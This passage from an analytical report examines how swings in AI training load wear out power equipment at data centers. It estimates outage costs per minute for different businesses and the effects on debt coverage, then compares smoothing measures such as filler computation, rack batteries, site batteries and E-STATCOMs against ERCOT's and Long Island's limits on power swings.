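| 12 | 13 hours | 7 days |
| 13 | 52 minutes | 27 hours |
| 14 | 3 minutes | 4 hours |
| 15 | 9 seconds | 28 minutes |
| 16 | Under 1 second | 3 minutes |

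If early wear raised q from 2% to 5%, a site with few spares would need about one more, and a site aiming for a few minutes of downtime a year would need two more.

*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* uses the same kind of binomial calculation for on-site gas plants. It limits the plant to 90% of its capacity, which leaves a margin of about 11%, and adds diesel generators that can carry the full load even with one out of service. Utilities commonly plan for a 15% margin, but the paper uses a smaller one because the data center it models has stable demand, so the 11% shouldn't be applied to a training site without checking.

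Load swings use up spare capacity on the example campus. If each generator supplies 100 MW, the campus needs ten to meet its 1,000 MW peaks but only eight to meet its 750 MW average. If a battery reliably flattened the load, eleven generators would include three spares instead of one. With each generator unavailable 2% of the time, the campus would then be short of power for about 25 minutes a year instead of seven days.

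### Why a shared load makes the table too optimistic

The calculation assumes that generators fail independently, which is implausible at an isolated AI site. In the simulation by Ghosh and colleagues, eight turbines feed a shared set of conductors and their combined output follows the training load, so every turbine takes a share of every swing in load. If the turbines are the same model and started work in the same month, they will also reach the end of their fatigue life at around the same time. When one stops, the others carry larger swings and wear faster.

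Suppose each generator is still out 2% of the time on average, but the figure is 1% for nine tenths of the year and 11% for the remaining tenth, perhaps during an especially harsh training run. The site would then be short of power for 14 days a year instead of seven with eleven generators, and for about 12 hours instead of three minutes with fourteen. The 1% and 11% are illustrative, but the example shows why extra machines give poor protection against a cause that affects all of them.

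Shared controls and fuel can also make every unit fail at once. If a sudden stop in a training job trips every turbine on overspeed, running spares doesn't help. Buyers should ask whether a supplier's reliability calculation includes such events and what load it assumes.

### What the outage surveys found

In surveys of data centers generally, power is the weakest point. FMLink's *Uptime’s 7th annual data center outage analysis shows improvement but new risks*, which summarizes the Uptime Institute's 2025 analysis, lists power as the leading cause of impactful outages, though outages overall were becoming rarer relative to the industry's growth. In the 2026 edition, power caused 45% of respondents' most recent impactful outages, down from 54% a year earlier. Only 96 people answered that question in the later survey, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points and the drop may be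 due to chance.

In an Uptime Institute survey of 129 respondents, 39% named UPS failures among the most common causes of their power outages, 34% named transfer switches and 28% named generators. Respondents could choose up to three causes. Malik's sources say two of these three types of equipment are wearing out. But the survey would count a UPS failure the same way whether the battery died from load swings, heat, age or neglect.

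The surveys also cover few of the sites in question. In May 2026, Donnellan and colleagues wrote that AI facilities were not yet a focus of their analysis and that the causes of failures there were "not yet well understood". They suggested that such sites may have more outages because of the scale and energy intensity of their computing. They also noted that developers built some large training sites quickly, using designs with relatively low resilience, like those of cryptocurrency mines, although more recent evidence suggests a trend toward more resilient sites. Three months later, a consultant at the same institute told Malik that batteries were failing early around the world. Both statements can be true, because a consultant can see a problem at several clients' sites before anyone knows how common it is.

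### Is availability near 80% at some sites?

Malik's article quotes one unnamed person involved in financing data centers as saying that some were seeing uptime "closer to 80%", which would mean about 73 lost days a year. Someone in that role may well see operating figures that outsiders don't, but the article doesn't give the number of sites, the period or the definition of uptime, and it doesn't quote the person as blaming load swings.

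Ordinary outages could hardly add up to 73 days. Of the publicly reported outages the Uptime Institute tracked in 2025, 55% ended within 12 hours, and it would take 146 outages of 12 hours each to reach 73 days. Half of the operators in its 2025 survey had no impactful outages in three years. If the 80% refers to whole-site outages, those facilities are in a very different condition from the rest of the industry.

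Other explanations are more plausible. A site with ten generators, no spares and machines that each work 98% of the time would have full power 82% of the time. For most of the other 18%, one generator would be down and the site could still run about nine tenths of its load. A new site's figure may also be low because of one long repair, or because it includes months when part of the site was still under construction. The figure may instead measure productive computing time, which can be low without any power problem because operators of training sites repeatedly stop and restart jobs when computer components fail.

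The claim could therefore be true, but it is almost useless for judging another site. A lender who hears such a figure should ask how many hours were lost to each cause, with partial losses listed separately from complete ones.

### Why first power in West Texas moved to 2028

At the other extreme, Microsoft reportedly required 99.999% reliability from Joulent and Chevron's campus, or at most 5.3 minutes of outage a year. A single 53-minute outage would use up ten years' allowance.

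This target is hard for an isolated plant to meet. Fortune lists at least seven large GE Vernova turbines and several smaller ones. When one large turbine stops, the others and any batteries must immediately replace a substantial share of the supply, so the extra engineering time that Joulent's Chris James described is believable.

However, the project's dates suggest another explanation. *Chevron selects West Texas for first AI data center power project* (Crowley, 2025) reported that Chevron expected to make its final investment decision in early 2026 and have the plant operating in 2027. Chevron was still negotiating with an unnamed customer. When it announced the signed agreement with Microsoft in June 2026, it expected to make the decision by the end of 2026 and deliver first power in 2028. Quartz (2026) put first power in late 2028.

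The investment decision and first power both slipped by up to a year, and the time between them stayed about the same. Slow negotiations or financing would produce this pattern, as would extra engineering if Chevron had to finish it before committing the money. Microsoft's reliability requirement may also have prolonged the negotiations. Chevron gave no reason for the date in its announcement.

If James's account is right, the delay is reasonable evidence that developers now take longer to plan for reliability. Linking the delay to load swings is still an inference, because a plant with no grid connection would need careful engineering to reach 99.999% reliability even under a perfectly steady load.

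## Putting a price on an outage

Malik reports that estimates of the revenue an AI data center loses in an outage range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars a minute, depending on the type of facility and its workload. That range is roughly hundredfold, so it is of little use for a particular site until someone works out whose revenue the estimates measure.

Jason Hoffman, the chief strategy officer of Switch, told Malik that the main cost of a premature failure is the idle computing capacity, not the broken pump or breaker. If a 1 GW site earns $10 billion a year, shutting down the whole site for nine hours loses more revenue than a $10 million turbine repair costs. But if enough spare generators keep the computers running, the repair may be nearly the whole cost.

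Early wear also costs money even when it doesn't cause an outage. If $100 million of generators last 10 years instead of 20, the owner pays an extra $5 million a year, which is about four hours of the same site's revenue.

### Revenue per gigawatt

A gigawatt of rented computing brings in around $10 billion a year, according to several sources. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*). It ended the quarter with a little over 1.7 GW running, about 200 MW more than at the start, so it was earning roughly $9 billion a year per gigawatt. Creative Strategies' *Neoclouds and the Three Business Models* gives $10 billion to $12 billion for the same company. According to Claw Times, another GPU cloud, IREN, has a five-year, $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft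 for 200 MW, which also works out to $9.7 billion a year per gigawatt.

$10 billion a year is about $19,000 a minute. Each minute without power would save the example campus only about $750, the price of 12.5 MWh of electricity at $60 per MWh, while interest, wages and depreciation continue.

Other businesses earn far less or far more from the same gigawatt. The table's first row uses a Texas lease described in Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, and the second uses a figure from Creative Strategies. The last four rows use estimates from the research firm SemiAnalysis in *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026).

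| Who earns the money | Revenue per gigawatt a year | Loss per minute if 1 GW stops |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord, at $65 per kilowatt a month | $0.8 billion | $1,500 |
| Landlord Core Scientific | $1.4 billion | $2,700 |
| CoreWeave, third quarter of 2026 | $9 billion | $17,000 |
| GPU cloud charging $3 per GPU-hour | $12 billion | $23,000 |
| Microsoft, for capacity OpenAI uses | $14 billion | $27,000 |
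| SpaceX, for capacity at short notice | $30–50 billion | $57,000–95,000 |
| AI developer selling inference | Over $100 billion | Over $190,000 |

Under the Texas lease, the cost of an outage in one building can span almost the whole range, depending on which company bears it. The landlord, Ionic Digital, originally leased 234 MW to the GPU cloud Nscale, which plans to install about 104,000 GPUs there and serve Microsoft. At full operation, a one-minute outage would cost Ionic about $350 in rent and Nscale about $5,200 at $3 per GPU-hour. It would cost Microsoft about $45,000 if Microsoft used all the chips to sell inference at the rate in the last row. These losses can't simply be added together, because any payment Microsoft withholds from Nscale is a loss to Nscale but a saving to Microsoft.

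### Who could lose $100,000 a minute

A loss of $100,000 a minute implies revenue of about $53 billion a year. Among companies that rent out capacity, SpaceX comes closest. Google has agreed to pay it $920 million a month for about 110,000 NVIDIA chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is $21,000 a minute, or about $11.50 per chip per hour. The $3 estimate in the table implies about 457,000 chips per gigawatt, so the chips Google is renting would need roughly 240 MW if each draws the same power. An outage at a full gigawatt rented at Google's price would lose about $87,000 a minute.

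Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a larger customer. Once all the capacity is delivered, it will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, or $71,000 a minute, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). If all the capacity serving both customers stopped at once, SpaceX would lose about $92,000 a minute. That capacity is spread over more than one data center, so an outage at a single site would cost less.

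Losing "hundreds of thousands" of dollars a minute therefore requires a different business or a much larger site. A loss of $200,000 a minute is equivalent to $105 billion a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that OpenAI or Anthropic could earn about that much a year from a gigawatt by selling inference. The estimate comes from SemiAnalysis' own simulator, which it sells access to, and depends on having enough paying users to keep the chips busy. A developer with spare capacity elsewhere could also reduce the loss by redirecting some requests. A 5 GW campus would lose $95,000 a minute at ordinary rental rates, but SemiAnalysis expects SpaceX to have only about 2 GW in total by the end of 2026.

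The top of the range is also usually too high for damage from load swings, because sites that only sell inference earn the most per minute but are among the least exposed to large swings. The exception is a site where training and inference share turbines and batteries. A training job there could wear out equipment that the much more lucrative inference service depends on.

### What general downtime surveys measure

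Splunk's *The Hidden Costs of Downtime* (2026) gives an average of $15,000 a minute, but this isn't comparable with the $19,000 above. Splunk, a software company, surveyed 2,000 executives at the world's largest companies, most of which use data centers rather than run them. Hathi (2026), in *Beyond the $600 Billion Cost of Downtime*, gives $300 million a year per company, including regulatory fines and ransomware payments. At $15,000 a minute, that is nearly 14 days of downtime a year, so much of that downtime probably affects individual systems. The average is mainly useful for tracking change over time. Splunk put the combined cost for these companies at $400 billion a year in *conf24* (2024) and at $600 billion two years later.

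In the Uptime Institute's 2025 survey of data center operators, 57% said their most recent major outage had cost more than $100,000, and one in five said more than $1 million (Donnellan et al.). Only 94 people answered, and few probably ran large AI sites. At a gigawatt site, an outage costing $19,000 a minute would pass $1 million in 53 minutes.

### Training work lost and restart time

A training job that loses power also loses the work it has done since its last checkpoint. After power returns, the operator has to restart the computers, replace any that failed and reload the saved model. The computing time lost is roughly

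D + T/2 + R,

where D is the length of the outage, T is the time between checkpoints and R is the restart time. The middle term is T/2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the work lost in a failure but pause the job more often. A common rule sets the interval at √(2CM), where C is the time a checkpoint takes and M is the average time between failures. If a checkpoint takes 30 seconds and failures stop the job every 12 hours on average, the best interval is about 27 minutes. The table assumes 30 minutes between checkpoints, 20 minutes to restart, and one job that uses the whole site.

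| Length of outage | Computing time lost | Cost at $19,000 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 36 minutes | $0.7 million |
| 1 hour | 95 minutes | $1.8 million |
| 12 hours | 12 hours 35 minutes | $14.4 million |

Short outages therefore cost much more than their length suggests. One minute without power every week would cost about $36 million a year, even though the site would be available 99.99% of the time. An investor who looked only at availability would expect to lose about $1 million a year.

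The customer usually bears most of this difference. It pays for 35 minutes of computing that produce nothing new, although the cloud operator's service was down for only one minute. Donnellan and colleagues also warn that a major power or cooling failure at a training site could be expensive because of lost work, even if no end user notices it.

Training sites lose a lot of computing time without any power failure. Cawley (2026), in *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed*, reports an NVIDIA estimate that failures and restarts account for about 10% of the power used. If computing time is lost in the same proportion, that is more than 36 days a year, compared with 1.3 days for the weekly one-minute outage. An operator who blamed load swings for all its restarts would probably overstate the cost of those swings many times over.

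### Postponed work and partial outages

Some revenue is only delayed. At a site that earns $10 billion a year in rent, a 12-hour outage interrupts $13.7 million of revenue. If the customer agreed to add 12 hours to the end of a three-year contract, the operator would still collect the money, but three years late. At 7.9%, CoreWeave's average cost of debt, the delay would cost about $2.8 million.

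To make up time lost in an outage, an operator needs machines that would otherwise be idle, and there are few of those. CoreWeave's chief executive described its capacity as "sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). When a full site makes up an hour for one customer, the operator can't sell that hour to another. Users of an AI service may repeat a request after a one-minute outage, but after several hours many will have gone to a competitor or given up. A training customer can repeat the lost work but can't recover sales it missed because its new model was late.

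At $10 billion of computing revenue per gigawatt per year, opening the 2.67 GW campus in West Texas a year late would also postpone about $27 billion of revenue, as much as the campus would lose in five years at 80% availability. This comparison makes rushing look better than it is, because an owner who plans for a delay can wait to buy the chips, while an owner with an outage has already paid for chips that sit idle.

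An outage's cost depends as much on the share of the site that stops as on how long it lasts. Suppose a gigawatt campus has ten equal halls and one loses power for 12 hours. If each hall serves a different customer, the operator loses about $1,900 a minute, or $1.4 million over the 12 hours. If one training job runs across all ten halls, the whole job stops until it can restart on the other nine. With the same checkpoint and restart times as before, the total is then about $2 million. If the job can't run with a tenth of its GPUs missing, losing one hall costs as much as a full stop, $14.4 million.

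### Who pays under leases, cloud contracts and insurance

The landlord usually has the smallest exposure. Ionic's 10.5-year lease to Nscale is "triple-net", which normally means the tenant pays for maintenance, insurance and property taxes on top of the rent. Tenants often have to keep paying rent while their own equipment is broken. The landlord may be more exposed if it promised to supply the power, so it helps to check who owns the generators and batteries.

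A cloud operator sells working computers, so it carries more of the risk. In its release on Business Wire, CoreWeave counts future revenue from signed contracts subject to "availability of service requirements". Cloud contracts commonly compensate customers with service credits, which are discounts on the bill when availability falls below an agreed level. The operator's cost can jump suddenly at that level. Suppose a contract worth $10 billion a year gives back 10% of the monthly fee if availability falls below 99.9%. The operator owes no credits for the first 44 minutes of outage in a month, but one more minute costs it $83 million. If the contract paid back only the time lost, the same outage would cost the operator less than $1 million. Many contracts also cap the credits and rule out other compensation, so the customer bears the rest of its loss.

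Losing the contract could cost more than any credit. Either side could end the Anthropic agreements on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's May prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026). The terms Anthropic filed in October keep the 90 days but allow no notice before January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Google can also leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski (2026), in *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Its contract is worth about $30 billion through June 2029 at the full monthly rate, but the 90-day notice period guarantees less than $3 billion.

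These clauses let a customer leave an unreliable site without proving what broke. A customer that can't find comparable capacity elsewhere may still put up with many outages. Kowalski reports that Elon Musk says Google wants more capacity from SpaceX.

Customers who pay in advance take on some of the operator's risk. CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over three months, according to Global Data Center Hub. If outages prevent CoreWeave from delivering the service, those customers may have to negotiate to get their money back.

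Insurance may cover less than an owner expects. Property policies commonly exclude wear and tear, although separate equipment breakdown cover may pay when a worn part fails suddenly. If a part cracks after millions of load swings, the insurer could argue that the crack is gradual wear, and the owner that the final break was an accident. Who pays may depend on the load record and the fracture surface. Cover for lost income usually starts only after a waiting period. With a 12-hour wait, the owner of a $10 billion site would bear the first $13.7 million of every outage, and most publicly reported outages end before the cover would start.

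### What 80% availability does to debt payments

At the 80% uptime that an unnamed financier described to Malik, the cash available to repay debt would fall by more than a fifth, because most costs stay the same. Lenders measure a project's ability to repay with the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after operating costs divided by the interest and principal due. If the ratio is below 1, the project can't make its debt payments from its own income.

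The table takes realistic inputs from IREN's contract, for which Claw Times gives expected revenue of $1.94 billion a year and an operating margin of about 85% before interest, tax and depreciation. It assumes hypothetical debt, with payments set to give a ratio of 1.3 at full availability, and revenue that falls in proportion to availability. Nothing suggests that IREN's site has had such outages.

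| Availability | Cash for debt payments | Coverage ratio | Left for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,649 million | 1.30 | $381 million |
| 95% | $1,552 million | 1.22 | $284 million |
| 90% | $1,455 million | 1.15 | $187 million |
| 80% | $1,261 million | 0.99 | $7 million short |

At 80% availability, the lenders would still receive almost everything due to them, but the owners would get nothing. In a less profitable project, with a margin of 60% and the same starting ratio, coverage would fall to 0.87, leaving the project 13% short on its debt payments. Loan agreements often stop payouts to owners well before the ratio falls to 1, so the owners could lose their income at 90% availability.

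CoreWeave shows how little room a heavily indebted company can have to absorb lost revenue. In the third quarter, its adjusted operating income was $379 million and its interest bill was $846 million. If outages had cut revenue by 5% without reducing costs, that operating income would have fallen by about half. A 20% cut would have turned it into a loss of about $350 million. These cuts are hypothetical, and CoreWeave's revenue beat its own forecast.

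### The warning of losses within 12 to 24 months

The same financier told Malik that, unless the problem is resolved, it could hit investors in certain projects within 12 to 24 months, or between August 2027 and August 2028. A site at 80% would lose revenue immediately, but new projects often borrow enough to cover interest during construction and hold several months of debt payments in reserve. Investors might therefore not be affected until that money ran low or the owner had to refinance. The first exit dates in the SpaceX contracts also fall in 2027. This makes the timing believable for a project that is losing a fifth of its revenue.

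Low uptime may not mean low revenue. If the 80% uptime figure measures productive computing time, and the customer pays for reserved machines whether or not they are running, the customer loses money but the project's lenders may not.

For now, high prices can also offset revenue lost to outages. CoreWeave's management said its prices rose about 25% in July 2026 and another 10% later in the quarter. An operator that could charge those prices on all its capacity would earn 10% more at 80% availability than it earned at full availability in June. Operators with long fixed-price contracts don't get this benefit, and Global Data Center Hub expects scarcity pricing to end when supply catches up. Poor reliability that high prices now hide could then suddenly become a problem for investors.

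Investors were already nervous in November 2026 for other reasons. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's shares had lost more than 40% in a month and some of its bonds yielded over 16%. It attributes investors' retreat to fears that rising interest rates had made capital harder to raise. A default in 2027 or 2028 would therefore confirm the financier's warning only if the project's records showed that equipment failures had cut its revenue.

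CoreWeave now plans to tie new debt to particular sets of contracts. If a few sites serve all the contracts behind a loan, the lenders will depend on the batteries and generators at those sites, and the company's other revenue will protect them less.

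## Choosing protection and testing that it works

A smoothing device protects only the equipment between it and the power source. A battery at the grid connection can shield a distant generator, but the full power swing still passes through the site's own transformers, UPS and racks. Smoothing inside the chips protects everything from the rack's power supply to the turbine. A buyer therefore has to check both where a device sits and how fast it reacts.

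Mohammadi and colleagues sort energy storage by its usual response time. Capacitors on the chip respond in milliseconds or less, rack batteries in milliseconds to seconds, and a conventional UPS within 20 milliseconds. Large site batteries usually work over minutes to hours, although their electronics can act much faster. They conclude that an AI site needs several of these layers together. On the example campus, the 0.5 hertz swing contains most of the power, but a few megawatts at higher frequencies may be what endangers a shaft.

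### Filler computation and power floors

The quickest protection to install is software that keeps the chips busy. When a GPU pauses its calculations to exchange results, the software runs throwaway arithmetic, such as multiplying large matrices, to keep the chip's power draw up. A power floor works inside the chip, which burns extra power whenever its draw would fall below a set minimum.

Both methods waste electricity. Holding the example campus at 1,000 MW would take an extra 500 MW in every low second, or 250 MW on average. At $60 per MWh, that costs $131 million a year. The extra power also becomes heat, so the cooling system would have to remove a third more heat. A floor of 900 MW would still cost $105 million a year and leave a swing of 100 MW.

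Filler removes slow swings well but can leave fast ones in place. If it starts 10 milliseconds after each drop in power, the 0.5 hertz swing almost disappears, but every cycle contains a 500 MW dip lasting 10 milliseconds. These dips have a 22.5 hertz component of about 4.6 MW, compared with 7.1 MW when the load changes instantly and there is no filler. To protect a shaft, the filler has to start before the useful work ends, or something else has to absorb the power until it does.

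Filler may also stop when a crash stops the training job. Jensen and colleagues point out that the whole swing then reaches the equipment upstream. Scheduling software can fill some of the gaps with useful work instead, which wastes less energy, but it can't guarantee a limit on the swings. Google's software nearly halved the swings in one workload. The same reduction on the example campus would leave a swing of 250 MW.

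### Ramp control and capacitors

Chips can also limit how fast their power changes. NVIDIA's GB300 racks cap power when a job starts and burn some power when it ends. This costs very little if it happens only occasionally. If the example campus took 10 seconds to go from full power to zero, it would burn 1.4 MWh, or about $80 of electricity.

Ramp control costs more if it acts on every training step, especially if it makes the chips wait for power. Stretching each change in power from almost nothing to 100 milliseconds would cut the 22.5 hertz wave by about 90%. The chips could create both ramps by burning extra power, starting the upward ramp before they need the power for computing. The campus would then use an extra 25 MW on average, at a cost of $13 million a year. If the chips instead delayed their return to full power, they would lose up to 50 milliseconds of computing in each two-second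 cycle. That would be up to 2.5% of the site's output, worth up to $250 million a year at $10 billion per gigawatt.

The capacitors in a GB300 rack can cover disturbances of up to 60 milliseconds without burning extra power, which is enough for a short delay in starting filler. They can't smooth a load that alternates between one second of high power and one second of low power. For that, a 120-kilowatt rack that behaves like the example campus needs 30 kilojoules of storage, or about 330 kilojoules if each level lasts 11 seconds. For racks with NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips, buyers should ask how many kilojoules the rack can absorb and release in every cycle, and whether it can do so for longer than the one to two years that Oracle gives for some newer NVIDIA racks.

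### Batteries in the rack

A rack battery can supply the extra power needed in the high second and recharge in the low one, so it wastes much less energy than filler. If the batteries on the example campus lost 12% of the energy passing through them, they would waste 15 MW, which would cost about $8 million a year.

Some batteries don't respond until software detects the change in power, which can take up to a second. On the example campus, the load would have changed back by then, so the battery would make the swing worse.

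EasyRider, the rack device from Jensen's team, avoids this delay with sensors and control circuits that act directly on the battery's converter. When the rack's current drops, the battery absorbs the difference, then gradually reduces its own current so the supply has time to adjust. Software only corrects the battery's charge level, so a software crash doesn't immediately stop the smoothing.

The prototype active filter in the team's September 2026 paper supplies up to 10 kilowatts at 400 volts through two 5-kilowatt converters in parallel. Jensen and colleagues put the parts at $3,500. At that price, parts for 1,000 MW of racks would cost $350 million, or about 13 days of revenue for a site that earns $10 billion a year. Assembly, certification and spare units would add to the cost, but mass production would probably make the parts cheaper.

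The paper shows the filter holding a 40 MW cluster's ramps to 2 MW per second, about a hundredth of the steepest unfiltered rate. The team built only the 10-kilowatt version and scaled up the result. The scaling argument is sound because if every rack changes its power by no more than 5% of its rating per second, the racks together can't exceed 5% of their combined rating per second, even without communicating.

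All the rack's power passes through the rack filter's voltage regulator, so a failed regulator can shut the rack down. A poorly damped filter can also start oscillating when the load changes. If the battery becomes completely full or empty, the filter can smooth load changes in only one direction.

### UPS batteries, site batteries and flywheels

Smoothing the load with the UPS batteries needs little new equipment, but it uses up charge and battery life that the site needs in an outage. Mohammadi and colleagues give a response time of 0.5 to 10 seconds for UPS systems that support grid frequency. That is too slow for a one-second swing, so a UPS advertised as "grid-interactive" doesn't necessarily smooth training loads.

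A site battery sits between the whole load and the generators or grid. Haggi and Morankar, engineers at the consultancy WSP, place one battery on the load side to protect gas turbines from load spikes and another on the generation side, sized as a reserve for outages. Using two batteries prevents the smoothing of spikes from draining the reserve.

The battery's power rating limits how much of the swing it can remove. On the example campus, a 50 MW battery would cut the swing from 500 to 400 MW, a 150 MW battery would cut it to 200 MW, and a 250 MW battery would remove it entirely. Haggi and Morankar's sizing method also allows for unavailable units, aging, conversion losses, hot weather and a reserve margin. With 97% availability, a 5% loss of power in hot weather and a 10% margin, the requirement rises from 250 MW to nearly 300 MW.

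Even a large enough battery has to react quickly. If the campus takes 100 milliseconds to move between power levels, its demand changes by 5 MW every millisecond. A battery that responds one millisecond late leaves an error of 5 MW on each rise and 5 MW in the opposite direction on each fall, or 10 MW from peak to peak. A central controller that waits for measurements from around the site will probably lag by more than a millisecond. Ramping power more slowly at the chips or filtering it in the racks makes the battery's task easier.

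Jensen and colleagues also object that central batteries don't protect the wiring inside the building, that the owner has to buy for the expected peak load in advance, and that one fault can expose the generators to the whole swing. The team is promoting a rival design, but these are real drawbacks. A central battery has an advantage at an isolated site, where it can set the frequency itself. In simulations by Ghosh and his co-authors, a battery that did this worked far better than one that followed the turbines' frequency.

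Flywheels store energy in a spinning rotor and don't wear out chemically as batteries do, but they constantly lose some energy to friction and their bearings need maintenance. How they connect to the site is critical. A flywheel behind a power converter can speed up and slow down freely, so it needs only about 250 megajoules (69 kWh) of usable energy to flatten the example campus's power demand.

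A flywheel connected directly to an alternating-current machine can change speed only as much as the grid frequency does. To keep an isolated campus between 59.9 and 60.1 hertz by inertia alone, the rotors would have to store about 37,500 megajoules, more than nine times the energy stored in the 1,000 MVA of turbines in the earlier calculation. The flywheel would also add a shaft with its own torsional modes.

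### Converters at the grid connection

An E-STATCOM is a large power converter with supercapacitors, which store less energy than batteries but tolerate far more cycles. It connects beside the load where the site meets the grid, and absorbs or supplies power to keep the site's total draw from the grid steady. Bana, Zakkia and colleagues (2026) simulated one in *Grid-Forming E-STATCOMs for Stable Integration of Large-Scale Data Centers*. They work for Hitachi Energy, whose control system the device uses.

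The converter compensated for load variations faster than 0.01 hertz, or one cycle every 100 seconds. In one simulation, a load that varied at 0.25 hertz set off a 5 hertz oscillation between the data center's controls and the grid, and the converter absorbed most of that oscillation. In another, about 40% of the load oscillated at 7 hertz, which made the voltage flicker. The converter cut the flicker index from about 2.6 to within the planning limit of 0.8.

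Slower variations still reach the grid, and absorbing them would take more storage. The team didn't look for the smallest adequate converter, so the results show that the method can work but not what it would cost. The results also don't show what happens to a turbine shaft at its torsional modes. The natural frequency of the oscillation fell as the data center's load rose, so a converter tuned at half load might perform differently at full load.

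### Which measure protects which equipment

| Equipment at risk | Measures that can protect it | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Power supplies inside the rack | Filler, power floors, ramp control at the chip | Protection stops if the software crashes |
| UPS batteries | The same measures, or batteries in the rack | A UPS that smooths the load wears its own battery |
| On-site turbines and engines | Any of these, a site battery, or a flywheel behind a converter | Slow swings need the most storage |
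| Generators elsewhere on the grid | Any of these, or a converter at the grid connection | Small waves near a torsional mode |
| Cooling equipment | Filler or power floors for uneven heat; steadier voltage for motors | Filler adds heat |

Batteries don't reduce uneven heat, because the chips still heat up and cool down as before. For most large training sites, a sensible combination is ramp control for starts and stops, fast energy storage in the racks for training steps, and a site battery if the generators are isolated or close by. A site that only serves users may need none of these.

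### The limits that grid operators set

The wording ERCOT proposed in June 2026 would bar power from varying by more than 10 MW peak to peak within any five seconds, counting variations at frequencies between 0.1 and 55 hertz (Zhang and Rose (2026), in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*). ERCOT had planned to submit the formal rule change by the end of June, but Tang and colleagues still described the limit as a proposal in October.

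The final rule needs checking for how it treats one-off events. In February, ERCOT (2026) said that infrequent steps above 10 MW would not break the limit, but the June wording has no such exception. A separate Texas rule, which took effect on 1 August 2026, requires large computing loads to stay connected through voltage and frequency disturbances (ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026)) but doesn't limit their power swings.

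PSEG Long Island runs the Long Island Power Authority's grid. Its *Performance Requirements for Large Loads Connected to the LIPA System* (2026), issued on 18 February, applies to sites of 20 MW or more and to groups of sites whose loads rise and fall together. Besides setting the 3.5 MW limit between 5 and 55 hertz, it also limits slower swings. Between 0.1 and 5 hertz, any two neighboring frequency bands may contain at most 10 MW, and all the bands together at most 20 MW. These figures are amplitudes averaged over a minute.

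Hossain and colleagues complained that utilities had given no solid justification for their limits. PSEG Long Island did explain its method in a May presentation. Consultants based its limits on a typical steam turbine, a fatigue curve and deliberately cautious assumptions about the grid. A project that meets the limits can skip the detailed study, and one that doesn't can add smoothing or pay for a study showing that its location is safe. That seems a reasonable compromise, since the size of a safe swing depends heavily on frequency and location.

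| Grid operator or utility | Limit | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT | 10 MW peak to peak in any 5 seconds | Proposed |
| PSEG Long Island | 3.5 MW at 5–55 Hz; 10 MW and 20 MW at 0.1–5 Hz | Issued February 2026 |
| American Transmission Company | 25 MW in under 5 seconds, for loads over 200 MW | Proposed |
| Alberta Electric System Operator | 16 kW per 100 milliseconds, 160 kW in total | Draft |
| Southern Company | No figure in megawatts; sites must minimize swings in four frequency ranges | In its 2026 requirements |

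The last three rows rely on the summary by Hossain and colleagues, who took the Alberta and American Transmission figures from an industry report, Rashwan and Meridji (2026), in *Large Load Performance Requirements*. A developer should check them in the operators' current documents, especially the Alberta figure, because 160 kW is less than a three-thousandth of the example campus's swing. Southern Company's rule isn't lenient despite having no numerical limit, because the company can automatically disconnect a site whose oscillations persist.

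Meeting a limit doesn't prove every generator is safe. ERCOT's limit of 10 MW peak to peak is an amplitude of 5 MW, which would be more than four times the safe amplitude if all of it fell on the most sensitive mode in Tang and colleagues' model grid. Zhang and Rose also warn that several sites may swing together, in which case ERCOT would need further measures. An isolated site has no grid operator to set a limit, so its owner has to agree on one with the generator manufacturer.

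### The example campus before and after smoothing

Without smoothing, the example campus would reach 50 times ERCOT's proposed limit. On Long Island, its 318 MW wave at 0.5 hertz would be 32 times the limit for that frequency range.

It would also fail between 5 and 55 hertz, where its largest wave, at 5.5 hertz, has an amplitude of 17 to 29 MW, depending on the ramp. The prescribed measurement would probably show even more, because it analyzes one second at a time. That is only half of the campus's cycle, so part of the slow swing appears in the higher bands. Without a correction, the worst pair of bands would average roughly 60 to 75 MW, about 20 times the limit.

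To estimate the effect of smoothing, suppose the racks use filters like EasyRider's. The smoothed power follows the load with a time constant of τ seconds, which means it closes about two thirds of any gap in that time. A ramp limit of 10% of rated power per second corresponds to a τ of 10 seconds. For a load that spends one second at each level, the remaining swing is

500 MW × tanh(1 / 2τ).

| Ramp limit per second | Remaining swing (ERCOT limit: 10 MW) | 0.5 Hz wave (Long Island limit: 10 MW) | Energy absorbed if the load drops from 1,000 MW to zero |
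|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 MW | 318 MW | None |
| 10% | 25 MW | 10.1 MW | 2.8 MWh |
| 5% | 12.5 MW | 5.1 MW | 5.6 MWh |
| 3% | 7.5 MW | 3.0 MW | 9.3 MWh |

EasyRider's 10% limit would therefore fail both rules, though only narrowly on Long Island. The 5% used in the September paper would pass on Long Island but not in Texas. At 3%, the campus would pass both, including the Long Island limit above 5 hertz. The filters work equally well at any size, but both rules set their limits in megawatts. A 40 MW cluster with the same pattern would swing by only 1 MW even at the 10% setting.

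These figures assume perfect filters on the whole load. Meeting the Texas limit requires removing 98% of the swing, and if filters failed or were missing on 2% of the racks, those racks alone would add a swing of 10 MW. If the E-STATCOM behaved like this simple filter, its 0.01 hertz setting would leave a swing of about 16 MW, so it too would need a slower setting or additional smoothing at the racks.

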